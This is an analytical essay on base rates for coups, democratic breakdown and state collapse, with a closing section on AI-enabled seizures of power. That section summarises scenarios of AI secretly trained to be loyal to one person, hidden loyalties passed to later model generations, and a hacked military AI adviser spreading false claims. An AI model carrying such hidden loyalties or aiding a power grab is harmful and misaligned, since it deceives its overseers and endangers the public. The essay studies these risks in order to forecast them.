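Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) applied some of these lessons in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*. They repeatedly picked ten years at random from 1975 to 1999, trained a model on the 25 years before each one, and checked its forecasts. At each step they added whichever predictor most improved the forecasts, and they stopped when adding another made no clear difference. This left three predictors: type of government, infant mortality and the number of years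 since the last instability. They then tested the models on later years that they hadn't used to choose the predictors.

Baillie and colleagues' data contained 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years from 1976 to 2017, a base rate of 2.0%. They measured performance by the *area under the precision-recall curve*, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the forecaster lowers the threshold to catch more of the onsets. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate, and a perfect one scores 1. The one-year-ahead model scored 0.108, about five times the score of a random ranking, but most of its alarms were still false. Baillie and colleagues suspect that earlier models with more predictors looked better partly because they had fitted chance patterns in the data.

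### Forecasting coups

Ulfelder, who had been the task force's research director, published coup forecasts for each year from 2012 to 2015. The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014) gives his estimates for 2014, including 0.15% for the United States, 0.14% for Greece, 0.21% for Cuba and 1.43% for Iran. Based on tests on past data, he expected nearly 80% of the countries with coup attempts to be in the top fifth of his ranking, which would contain 32 of the around 160 countries ranked. If four countries had an attempt, about three would be among those 32, so each of the 32 would have roughly a 10% chance.

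In May 2014 the army seized power in Thailand. The country had been tenth on Ulfelder's list and, according to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), fourth among 168 countries in a forecast another team had prepared for the task force a month before the coup. That forecast covered any irregular change of regime, including successful protests and rebellions. Thailand had already had more than a dozen coups and coup attempts, so a forecaster who knew only its history would also have put it near the top.

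Two members of that team, Michael Ward and Andreas Beger, took over from Ulfelder and produced forecasts for 2017. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) describes the two methods used: lasso regression, which gives weight only to the variables that improve prediction, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers used each method to estimate the chance of a successful coup and the chance of a failed one, averaged the two methods' estimates, and calculated the chance of at least one attempt. For Turkey, a 4% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one gave about a 10% chance of an attempt.

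The models were trained on data from 1960 to 2006 and tested on data from 2007 to 2016. The combined forecast had an AUC-ROC of 0.806, which means there was about an 81% chance that it gave a randomly chosen country-year with a coup attempt a higher risk than a randomly chosen one without. Its precision-recall score was only 0.052. The models were good at ranking countries by risk, but most countries near the top still had no coup.

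Ward and Beger's later forecasts for 2020 had almost the same record. Predictive Heuristics reports tests on 2010 to 2019, when 1.2% of country-years had an attempt. The AUC-ROC was 0.810, and the precision-recall score was 0.047, about four times the base rate. Only 18 country-years in the test period had an attempt, so a few surprises could have changed these scores noticeably.

The models are least reliable at predicting the total number of coups. The forecasts in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) implied about five attempts that year. Ward and Beger warned that this was probably too many, because the models were fitted to data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, while the average since 2001 had been two to four. They suggested that mobile phones and the internet might have made coups easier to suppress. A forecast that assumed the lower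 rate would last would have been too low for the early 2020s, when coups became more common again.

Another problem is that the 2017 analysis left out about 30% of past coup attempts, usually because the World Bank had no economic data for the country in that year. Many of the missing country-years were from newly independent states in the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were especially likely.

For the United States, Ward and Beger's models gave a 2% chance of a coup attempt in 2017 and ranked the country 103rd of 161, well above almost all other rich democracies in risk. The reason was its infant mortality, which is high for such a wealthy country. Ulfelder's estimate three years earlier had been 0.15%. If each rate stayed the same for fifty years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 7% by Ulfelder's estimate and 64% by Ward and Beger's.

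These two forecasts differ by a factor of 13, more than the tenfold difference between the informal reference classes that Liptrot compared. A statistical model's predictors determine its reference class, and a variable that works well worldwide can be irrelevant in one country. For example, few people would expect better care for newborns to reduce the risk of a coup in the United States. The overprediction that Ward and Beger admitted can't explain the gap, because reducing their total from five attempts to three would lower the American figure only to 1.2%.

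Ward and Beger also said that their models could not account for a particular president or a break with American traditions, which many people were worried about in early 2017. They used Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, so even a perfect forecast would have left out a president's attempt to seize more power.

Slow-moving predictors such as infant mortality are better at showing where a coup may happen than when. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes a student project on 150 countries over four decades, in which rapid political and economic change predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. If that finding holds up, a country whose institutions are deteriorating quickly deserves more attention from forecasters than its average score suggests.

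### Instability models in 2026

The task force's best-known model can no longer produce new forecasts. Baillie and colleagues point out that nobody has updated its measure of state discrimination since 2009. The public Polity dataset, which supplies the most important predictor, ends in 2018. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains Polity, lost its US government funding in February 2020, after Ward had developed an algorithm to code the scores automatically. The center has paused updates until it finds new funding.

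The center still publishes its judgments about the United States, and these show how much a model's forecasts can depend on a few coding decisions. In 2016 it reclassified American political competition as factional, which it says put the country at high risk of instability under the task force's model. A few months later, Ward and Beger's coup models ranked the country fairly low for coup risk. The two forecasts concern different outcomes, but someone looking for a single measure of American political risk could have cited either.

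The center has since recorded an attempted coup on January 6, 2021, and a successful "presidential coup" and an adverse regime change on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. It cites the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have broad legal immunity, and rates the president's authority as unlimited. The American score fell eight points to 0, more than the six-point drop needed for an adverse regime change.

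Trump had won an election, and the center codes the choice of president as competitive. The inauguration was not a coup under Powell and Thyne's rules, because nobody illegally unseated a chief executive. Other scholars could also reject the judgment that the president's authority is unlimited. Forecasters who accept it must add an onset to the class of old, rich democracies. Otherwise, they must decide whether to still use the center's other scores for the United States.

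EIFO, Denmark's export and investment fund, published a ranking of the riskiest political regimes in 2025, using a model built with advice from Aarhus University. The model uses the type of government, the strength of institutions, the economy and past instability. EIFO notes that civil wars, coups and mass protests became less common from the late 1990s until about 2011, but that protests then increased, followed by violent conflict and coup attempts since 2020. UNDP (2026), the United Nations' development agency, also sees the 2025 crises in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin as part of a continuing trend. A model trained mainly on the quieter years would probably predict too few of these events.

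### Collapse over centuries

People who worry about institutional collapse often have a century or more in mind, while these models forecast one to four years ahead. Extending a yearly rate that far is risky even if the rate is correct. At the 1.7% a year of the 1995 to 2004 test, a stable country would have an 82% chance of at least one onset in a century, but this assumes that every country has the average risk. If the countries in the top fifth kept their 7.2% yearly risk and the others kept their 0.3%, nearly all of the first group would have an onset within a century, but only 26% of the second. The average would be 41%. Countries move between the groups, so the true figure is probably between 41% and 82%.

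Most of those onsets would be wars or changes of regime that the state itself survived. Studies of how long states last are more relevant to collapse. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that their lifetimes fitted a constant risk of ending, regardless of the empire's age. That risk is about 0.45% a year, or 37% a century.

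*The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study of hundreds of premodern states by Scheffer and colleagues, found instead that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then leveled off. Possible reasons include growing inequality, environmental damage and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. If the pattern still holds, a state's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

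Both studies count the end of a state from any cause, including conquest by a neighbor, which often ended ancient states but is now rare. A state's age is also not the same as the age of its democracy. A forecaster could reasonably use these studies to question the assumption that old institutions are safe, but not to estimate the yearly probability that a modern one will collapse.

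## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

In some reference classes, the event has never happened. Dividing zero by the number of trials gives a base rate of zero, but a few hundred trials without an event don't show that it is impossible. Two simple rules give more sensible estimates, though they work well only when the next case resembles the past ones.

### Two rules for a record of zero

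The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that an event (here, the sun failing to rise) has the same unknown probability *p* in every trial, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* trials in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a long run without it makes high values of *p* much less credible than low ones. Each value of *p* now has a weight of (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, where the factor *n* + 1 makes the weights add up to 1. Averaging *p* with these weights gives the chance of the event in the next trial:

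∫₀¹ *p* (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's *rule of succession* gives it a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. After 98 trials without the event, that chance is 1%. This is the event's frequency after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. For at least one event in the next *m* trials, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

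The *rule of three* gives an upper limit instead of a best estimate. It finds the value of *p* at which a record of *n* trials without the event would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the probability were above 3% per trial, 100 trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

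### Democracies that never fell

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. No democracy fell while its country's income per person was above $6,055 in 1985 prices, though 32 democracies spent a total of 736 country-years above that level. That level was Argentina's income per person in 1975, the year before a military coup there. Of 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell. Przeworski and Limongi called democracy "impregnable" in rich countries.

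Laplace's rule gives a yearly risk of 1/738, or about 0.14%, rather than zero. By the rule of three, the yearly risk was probably no more than 3/736, or 0.41%. Over fifty years, a single rich country's chance of losing its democracy is 6% under Laplace's rule and 18% at the upper limit.

Both figures flatter the record, because Przeworski and Limongi drew their line at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen. Any dataset has a richest failure, and there are always zero failures above it. Their own table of incomes shows what happens when the line moves. (With *s* events in *n* trials, Laplace's rule becomes (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).)

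| Income above | Country-years | Falls | Observed yearly rate | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 960 | 4 | 0.42% | 0.52% |
| $5,000 | 853 | 2 | 0.23% | 0.35% |
| $6,000 | 740 | 1 | 0.14% | 0.27% |
| $6,055 | 736 | 0 | 0% | 0.14% |
| $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 0.16% |

Lowering the line by $55 doubles the estimate. A round number chosen in advance, such as $6,000, would have been a fairer test.

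The two rules also treat the 736 country-years as separate trials, although a rich democracy's constitution, army and economy change little from one year to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the 23 years the average country spent above the line provide only as much information as five independent years. The 32 democracies then provide 160 trials, so Laplace's rule gives 0.6% a year and the upper limit rises to 1.9%. Countries also share dangers. If the main threat is a worldwide shock that would bring down many rich democracies at once, the study provides only 40 trials, one for each calendar year, and the upper limit on the yearly chance of such a shock is 7.5%.

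There is even less evidence on whether rich democracies survive economic crises. Przeworski and Limongi's table has only 136 years of stagnant or falling income above $6,000, though they write in the text that no democracy above the line fell in 252 years of economic crisis. One of the 136 years preceded Argentina's coup. Excluding it leaves 135 years with no falls, for which Laplace's rule gives 0.7% a year, with an upper limit of 2.2%.

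### Cases above the line

Kuvshinova (2011) described in The Moscow Times a study that called democracy "eternal" in countries with income per person above $10,000. Turkey was just below that threshold, at $9,910, and within a few years it had become the best-known candidate for an exception. Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016) warned that a dictatorship in Turkey would break Przeworski and Limongi's pattern, since the country was already more than a quarter richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

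Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Debate*, count Turkey as a democracy that ended between 2016 and 2018, when it was 70% richer than Argentina had been. They add the Maldives as another exception. In both countries, elected leaders took over. They found no successful military coup against a democracy richer than Argentina had been, though Thailand's in 2014 came close. Przeworski, by contrast, says in Gultasli's interview *Professor Przeworski* that only Thailand has broken the pattern, at a slightly higher income than Argentina's.

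The exceptions depend on who decides what a democracy is. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found a different richest failure under almost every measure:

| Measure | Richest democracy to fail | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | Malaysia, 2014 | $22,000 |
| Freedom House ("free" countries) | Hungary, 2018 | $26,000 |
| V-Dem (electoral democracy) | Hungary, 2018 | $26,000 |
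| V-Dem (liberal democracy) | Poland, 2016 | $25,000 |
| Lexical Index | Turkey, 2018 | $19,000 |

(These incomes are in more recent prices than Przeworski and Limongi's, but all are well above Argentina's level after allowing for inflation.)

Przeworski defines democracy as a system in which voters can remove the government through elections. Poland's and Hungary's governments later lost elections, so by that definition neither country had stopped being a democracy, but nobody could be sure of this in 2018. A forecaster who uses this definition will be unable to classify some cases for years.

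A few exceptions disprove a law that allows none, but they fit the estimate from Laplace's rule quite well. Suppose, for illustration, that about 40 democracies stayed above the line for 30 years after 1990, adding 1,200 country-years. At 0.14% a year, one or two of them should have fallen. Brownlee and Miao's model, fitted to a century of data, gives a democracy with an income of $20,000 per person a 97% chance of lasting twenty years, which is equivalent to a 0.15% chance of falling each year.

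### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule did well with rich democracies because the record was long. It does badly when the record is short, as *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) showed for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He treated each year of research since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually regarded as the start of the field, as a trial that had failed to produce AGI.

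By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, and Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. If each day counts as a trial instead of each year, the chance for the first year rises to 99.7%.

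Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% with a more sensible probability of success in the first trial, *f*. After *n* failures, the probability of success in the next trial is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *f* is 1/2. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Suppose *f* is 1/300 and there have been 70 years of failure. The chance of success is 1/370, or 0.27%, next year and 10/379, or 2.6%, over the next ten years. Those 70 years lowered the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so the result depends mostly on *f*. Davidson drew the same conclusion about his own forecast. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

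For rich democracies, by contrast, the record outweighs the starting guess. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, all democracies together fell at a rate of 2.4% a year, or about one in 41. Using that rate as *f* gives 1 / (41 + 736), or 0.13% a year, almost the same as Laplace's 0.14%. The starting guess has little effect here because it is worth only 41 trials against a record of 736, whereas a guess worth 300 trials dominates a record of 70.

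The formula also assumes a particular level of confidence in the starting guess, *f*. In an example from Epoch AI, a forecaster starts at 1 in 100 and sees 100 failures. The formula lowers the estimate to 1 in 200, but a forecaster ten times as confident in the starting guess would lower it only to 1 in 110.

To choose *f*, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build, inventions that had transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favored a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for a calendar year. He acknowledged that people who weigh these classes differently will get different answers.

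### Counting trials in computing power

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting trials in a field that is speeding up. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the computing power behind the largest system doubled 60 times in the past 70 years and will double 20 more times in the next ten. The next ten years are a seventh as long as the past 70, but the next 20 doublings are a third as many as the past 60. To keep the starting guess equally strong, we set *f* to 1/257, because 257 is to 60 as 300 is to 70. The chance of success in the next decade is then 20 / (257 + 60 + 20 − 1), or 6.0%, instead of the 2.6% we get by counting years.

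Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036 followed this pattern:

| Trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In his central estimate, he gave a weight of 30% to each kind of trial and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. The weighted average is 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or about 8%. His full calculation, which allowed for a later starting date and reduced the weight of any rule that implied success was likely by 2020, also gave about 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

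A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method "useless", arguing that building AGI has no clear first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials need not be real. The formula describes how much time, labor or computing power someone thinks AGI might require, and a person can hold such a belief without imagining a series of trials. This is a good defense of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that anyone has a well-founded belief of that kind.

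A more practical objection is that the method ignores what AI can already do. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that this probably made the method's short-term forecasts too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. The same omission later became a reason to think the forecasts too low. Forecasters who follow AI's recent progress now expect AGI much earlier, so the 8% is mainly of historical interest. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) rated Davidson's the best outside-view model of when transformative AI will arrive, but even the best such model is only a starting point, and a few years of direct evidence can outweigh it.

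### Testing whether an event lies outside its precedents

In 2020, Przeworski still thought the outright collapse of democracy in a country as rich as the United States was unimaginable, according to Democracy Paradox's *Adam Przeworski* (2020). *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (Przeworski, 2025) applied his statistical model to the country in February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. The model uses income and the number of times power has passed between parties through elections, which for the American presidency was 23. The estimated chance of democracy dying was 1 in 1.8 million country-years. Przeworski did not believe this estimate, writing that he could find no precedent for what was happening and that his results did not equip him to understand it. He has since told Gultasli that American democracy is "truly in danger".

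By the rule of three, supporting a risk as low as 1 in 1.8 million per year would take 5.4 million country-years without a failure, which no record could provide. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* quotes Przeworski in 2020 giving the same figure per election and saying that the American total of 22 changes of party was the world record. The model therefore estimated how risk falls with changes of party using countries that had fewer of them, then extrapolated to the United States.

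King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, warned that forecasts far from the data can rest on convenient assumptions that few people would defend. They proposed testing whether a new case falls inside the *convex hull* of the past cases. If we plot each case as a point on a graph with two variables, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A new case inside the hull is a weighted average of past cases, while a forecast for one outside it has to extend the pattern beyond them.

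A case can fall outside the hull even if none of its features is extreme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the past cases are a country with an income of $5,000 and 100 years of democracy, another with $40,000 and ten years, and a third with $5,000 and ten years. A country with $35,000 and 90 years is within the range of each variable, but it is outside the hull, whose upper edge is a straight line from the first country to the second and is at only about 23 years when income is $35,000. The data include no rich country with a long history of democracy, so they can't show whether having both protects a country more than having just one.

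King and Zeng's test needs no statistical model, and Hanner and Keppler explain that a forecast that fails it will probably change when someone tries a different model. Treisman's estimates for the United States show how large such changes can be. The most recent yearly chance of a democratic breakdown was 0.04% by the Polity measure, 0.6% by Freedom House's, 0.07% by V-Dem's and 0.00002% by the Lexical Index. All four are low, as Treisman noted, but the highest is 30,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a breakdown.

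The test has two limits. With many variables, nearly every new case falls outside the hull, so the forecaster must decide which variables matter. A new case also falls outside the hull when it has any feature that no past case had, even if that feature makes no difference.

To judge whether a difference matters, a forecaster has to ask why the past rate was low and whether the same causes still operate. Przeworski and Limongi suggested that fighting for a dictatorship is less worthwhile in a rich country, because extra income matters less to people who already have plenty and the country recovers more slowly from the destruction. This argument concerns violent struggle. It gives much less reason to expect wealth to prevent an elected leader from weakening the courts and the press over ten years, since doing so destroys very little.

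The recent record fits this worry. Brownlee and Miao found that since 2000 the yearly risk of a coup against an electoral democracy has fallen by 0.9 percentage points, while the risk of a takeover by its own leader has risen by 0.6 points. The total risk fell slightly, but only because coups became less likely, and wealth seems to prevent coups better than it prevents takeovers by leaders.

Income may also be a proxy for something else that protects democracies. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* compares each country with its own past instead of with other countries, and finds that income no longer predicts moves away from democracy. If so, rich democracies may be safe because of their long histories, and a country that has recently grown rich may not be as safe. *Democracy, Development and the International System* emphasizes the influence of the great powers, since democracies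 are most common when the dominant powers are democratic. Przeworski and Limongi's 736 country-years all come from the Cold War, when the richest and most powerful country was a democracy.

They checked whether their rates held across different groups of countries. Among countries with incomes above $2,000, democracies fell at 1.2% a year both in states that already existed in 1950 and in those founded later. Below $2,000, the rate was 5.8% in the older states and 12% in the newer ones. So the rate held across old and new states, at least among the richer countries, but the data for both groups come from the same forty years.

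A check against recent data covers some of what that comparison missed. Treisman fitted simple models to data up to 1999, using only income and the strength of the state, and predicted how many democracies would fail from 2000 to 2018:

| Measure | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| V-Dem (electoral democracy) | 19 | 40 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 |

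Three of the four predictions are very accurate. The V-Dem model predicted fewer than half of the failures. It came close only after Treisman added more variables, so that result is not an out-of-sample test. It is hard to know which result to trust. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes a dispute over whether the experts who score countries have become stricter, which could lead them to record failures that did not happen. The best-known instability model also lost accuracy after 2004, so a model that does well in one test period may do worse in the next.

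A model can predict the right number of democratic failures worldwide and still be badly wrong about rich countries, because most democracies that fail are poor or young. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) says that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections (Verfassungsblog, *Losing Liberal Democracy*), so this is not the kind of failure that Przeworski and Limongi counted. It is still a large change in a country whose income and history should have made it one of the safest.

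### Mixing the old rate with a new one

A forecaster who doubts a reference class doesn't have to choose between trusting it and throwing it away. Let *a* be the yearly probability if the old class still applies, *b* the probability if it doesn't, and *q* the chance that it doesn't. Then

P = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

If *a* is 0.2%, *b* is 5% and *q* is 10%, the answer is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.68%. Of this, 0.5 percentage points come from the possibility that the old class no longer applies, and 0.18 from the historical record. Halving *a* would lower the answer to 0.59%, while halving *q* would lower it to 0.44%. More research on the old class therefore helps less than a better judgment of whether it still applies.

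The same arithmetic explains Przeworski's problem. If he thought there was a 10% chance that his model no longer applied, and a 5% yearly risk in that case, his estimate would be 0.5% a year, 9,000 times the model's figure of 1 in 1.8 million. His estimate would be almost the same if the model had given 1 in 10,000.

The chance of at least one event in ten years is 2.0% at the old rate and 40% at the new one, which gives 5.8% overall. Ten years without an event should also reduce *q*, but only from 10% to 6.4% by Bayes' rule, because such a decade has a 60% chance at the new rate and a 98% chance at the old one.

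Nobody can look up *q* or *b*, so anyone can use this formula to reach the number they wanted. Two safeguards are to publish all three inputs and to apply the same reasoning to many forecasts. Someone who used these inputs for 100 different events that had never happened should expect about six to occur within ten years. If none did, the forecaster has probably been too quick to declare that the past no longer applies.

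### Outcomes that leave no one to record them

All these methods assume that someone would have recorded the event if it had happened. Human extinction is the clearest exception, because anyone who checks the historical record will find no cases, however high the risk has been.

People disagree about what to conclude from survival. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction over the past 200 years was either 1% or 0.001%. The chance of surviving was 13% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the odds of the lower risk against the higher one should rise about sevenfold. Others think survival is no evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe extinction, so the odds should stay the same. Laplace's rule and the rule of three both implicitly treat survival as ordinary evidence.

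The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned that if we come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, and it has already lasted *n* years, the chance that it ends within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m*). Laplace's formula gives almost the same result. After 70 years, the chance of an end within the next ten is 12.5% by Gott's formula and 12.3% by Laplace's. A reader of Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objected that people who wonder when AGI will arrive are not spread evenly over the history of AI. If their number keeps doubling, about half of them will live during the last doubling period before AGI arrives, so a typical one should expect it soon. Someone could have made the same argument in 1980 and been wrong, though far fewer people were asking then.

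The problem is much smaller for coups and the collapse of single states, because neighbors, exiles and later governments keep records. It grows with the size of the event. A regime that controlled the whole world could destroy the evidence of how it came to power, and a collapse that ended writing would leave only ruins. For risks on that scale, smaller events of the same kind are better evidence than the absence of large ones, because witnesses survive to record them.

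## Whether past seizures of power and collapses inform AI risk

Past coups are a useful guide to AI risk only if the restraints that made them rare will still apply. In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that one of the main restraints could disappear. So far, anyone seizing a state has needed people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people could refuse. AI that surpasses top experts in the relevant work could replace them, which could let a small group or even one person seize power, including in an established democracy.

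### How AI could replace accomplices

Developers could train robots to be loyal to a leader, who would otherwise have to earn the loyalty of human soldiers. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which a military rushes to buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so some of the robots would carry out illegal orders.

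The loyalty could also be hidden. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would then build the next, until compromised systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

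A third danger is that only a few people have access to the best AI systems. They could use these systems to put more labor into hacking, weapons design and political strategy than the rest of the world combined. They might take over an army's robots by hacking them, or build drones in automated factories, where no human workers could warn anyone.

All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The first two dangers also require governments and armies to rely on it. The argument shows how old base rates could stop applying, but not how likely that is.

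### Did the need for cooperation keep coups rare?

Some coups have needed very few people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, reports that 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s (French troops soon restored him), 60 deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. It cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's explanation that coups are coordination games. Plotters can win if the rest of the army stands aside because it fears bloodshed, is confused about what is happening, or believes the coup has already succeeded.

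The number of accomplices therefore can't explain why coups are so rare in old democracies. Every army in the datasets consisted of people, yet some countries have had a dozen coups and others none. It is more convincing to argue that plotters in an old democracy rarely try because they expect officers, officials and courts to resist. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than fire the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line fired him, so refusals don't always work, but these two made the order far more damaging to Nixon.

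If this is right, AI would raise the risk by the largest factor in the countries that are now safest. Replacing people with robots could make a seizure of power much more likely in a country where thousands would refuse to help, but it changes little in one where ten soldiers can already take the capital. A forecaster who multiplies every country's base rate by the same number would miss this difference.

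### Matching each actor to a class

Someone trying to seize power with AI would probably be a head of state, a military officer, an official in charge of a state AI project, or the leader of an AI company. Each needs a different reference class:

| Who seizes power | Closest class | What AI would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Self-coups and incumbent takeovers | Officials and soldiers who might refuse orders |
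| Military officers | Coup attempts | Support from other units |
| Officials running a state AI project | Coup attempts | Command of any troops at all |
| Company leaders | No close class | An armed force and a place in the state |

Among the people who might use AI to seize power, military officers most resemble the plotters of past coups. In the military scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and can't be stopped. Plotters have long tried to create that impression by seizing radio stations. AI would make this old method work better, so the record of past coups remains relevant.

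Powell and Thyne's definition excludes company leaders because it requires perpetrators to belong to the state elite. The Cline Center's list includes outsiders, but hardly any of them ran a company. Hidden loyalties would be hard for any list to capture, because a company could spend years preparing compromised systems without any overt act, leaving researchers nothing to record until the final day. At best, the preparation would resemble the plots that existing lists often miss.

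### Private seizures of power

The English East India Company is the most familiar precedent for a company that came to rule a country. In 1757 its army of about 3,000 defeated the Bengal ruler's much larger army at Plassey, largely because one of the ruler's commanders had secretly agreed to hold back his troops. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers and further conquests. The British Parliament tightened its control of the company in 1773 and 1784, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

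This case shows that a private firm can use a commercial advantage to build an army and then a government. But the company conquered states abroad, some of them already weak and divided, and never threatened the government in London. It also needed a collaborator inside the opposing army.

Three smaller private ventures followed a similar pattern, and all targeted poor countries with weak institutions. William Walker, an American adventurer with a private force, made himself president of Nicaragua in 1856 and lost power within a year. In 1911 the banana trader Samuel Zemurray financed an armed expedition that helped return a former president of Honduras to office. In 2004 Zimbabwean authorities arrested a planeload of privately funded mercenaries on their way to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea.

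No company has overthrown the government of a rich democracy. With 2,000 country-years of experience, Laplace's rule would put the risk at 0.05% a year, but that estimate means very little because companies lacked the means to try in almost all of those years. The relevant exposure is time in which a company controls AI capable of replacing an army, and so far there has been none. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the risk of a company takeover from its causes. The East India Company is mainly useful for identifying warning signs, such as a firm acquiring a source of force or revenue that the state can't cut off.

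### What the old record still shows

Even if AI removes the need for accomplices, past seizures set some limits on how the risk could grow. The chance of a seizure is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. About half of past coup attempts succeeded, as did more than four-fifths of self-coups by elected leaders. A higher success rate could therefore at most double the number of successful coups and increase successful self-coups by at most a quarter. Any larger increase would have to come from more attempts.

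Attempts could become much more common, though. In the past, most people who tried to seize power thought they could win, and in old democracies hardly anyone thought so. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that many leaders are opportunists who would consider seizing power only if a clear chance appeared. In that case, attempts have been rare because chances were scarce, rather than because few leaders would take one.

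Legitimacy also matters while the economy depends on human workers, because strikes and civil disobedience can bring down a new ruler who controls the army. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI workers could make strikes harmless, but that requires automating much of the economy and not only the armed forces. Until then, people who seized power in a coup would face many of the same obstacles as past coup leaders.

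Competing AI companies could become a new kind of rival institution. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson says that even two separate AI companies would provide much of the protection against a coup. Each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot while the other's could shut it down. He also agrees with the interviewer that a company can't easily ask its staff to keep a coup secret, because they would talk. This second protection weakens as AI replaces staff.

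A plotter would also have to trust the AI not to turn on them, just as earlier plotters had to trust their fellow officers. 80,000 Hours points out that people may hesitate to use an AI to seize power if they suspect it has goals of its own.

Slow military adoption of AI may delay some routes to seizing power. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that any G20 country fields a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030 at 30%, and holding a capital would take far more than one such weapon. But this delay offers little protection against a company that secretly builds its own weapons, or against a president who uses AI for surveillance and selective prosecution.

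### Published estimates and their critics

Davidson has given one of the few explicit probabilities of an AI-enabled seizure of power. In the AXRP interview, he put it at 10% for the United States, "but it's very made up", and gave no deadline. He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that the government could take control of it if it tried, and that chief executives would face few effective checks. He was less sure that a leader would decide to do something truly egregious or that the plan would work, and gave each of those steps about 40%.

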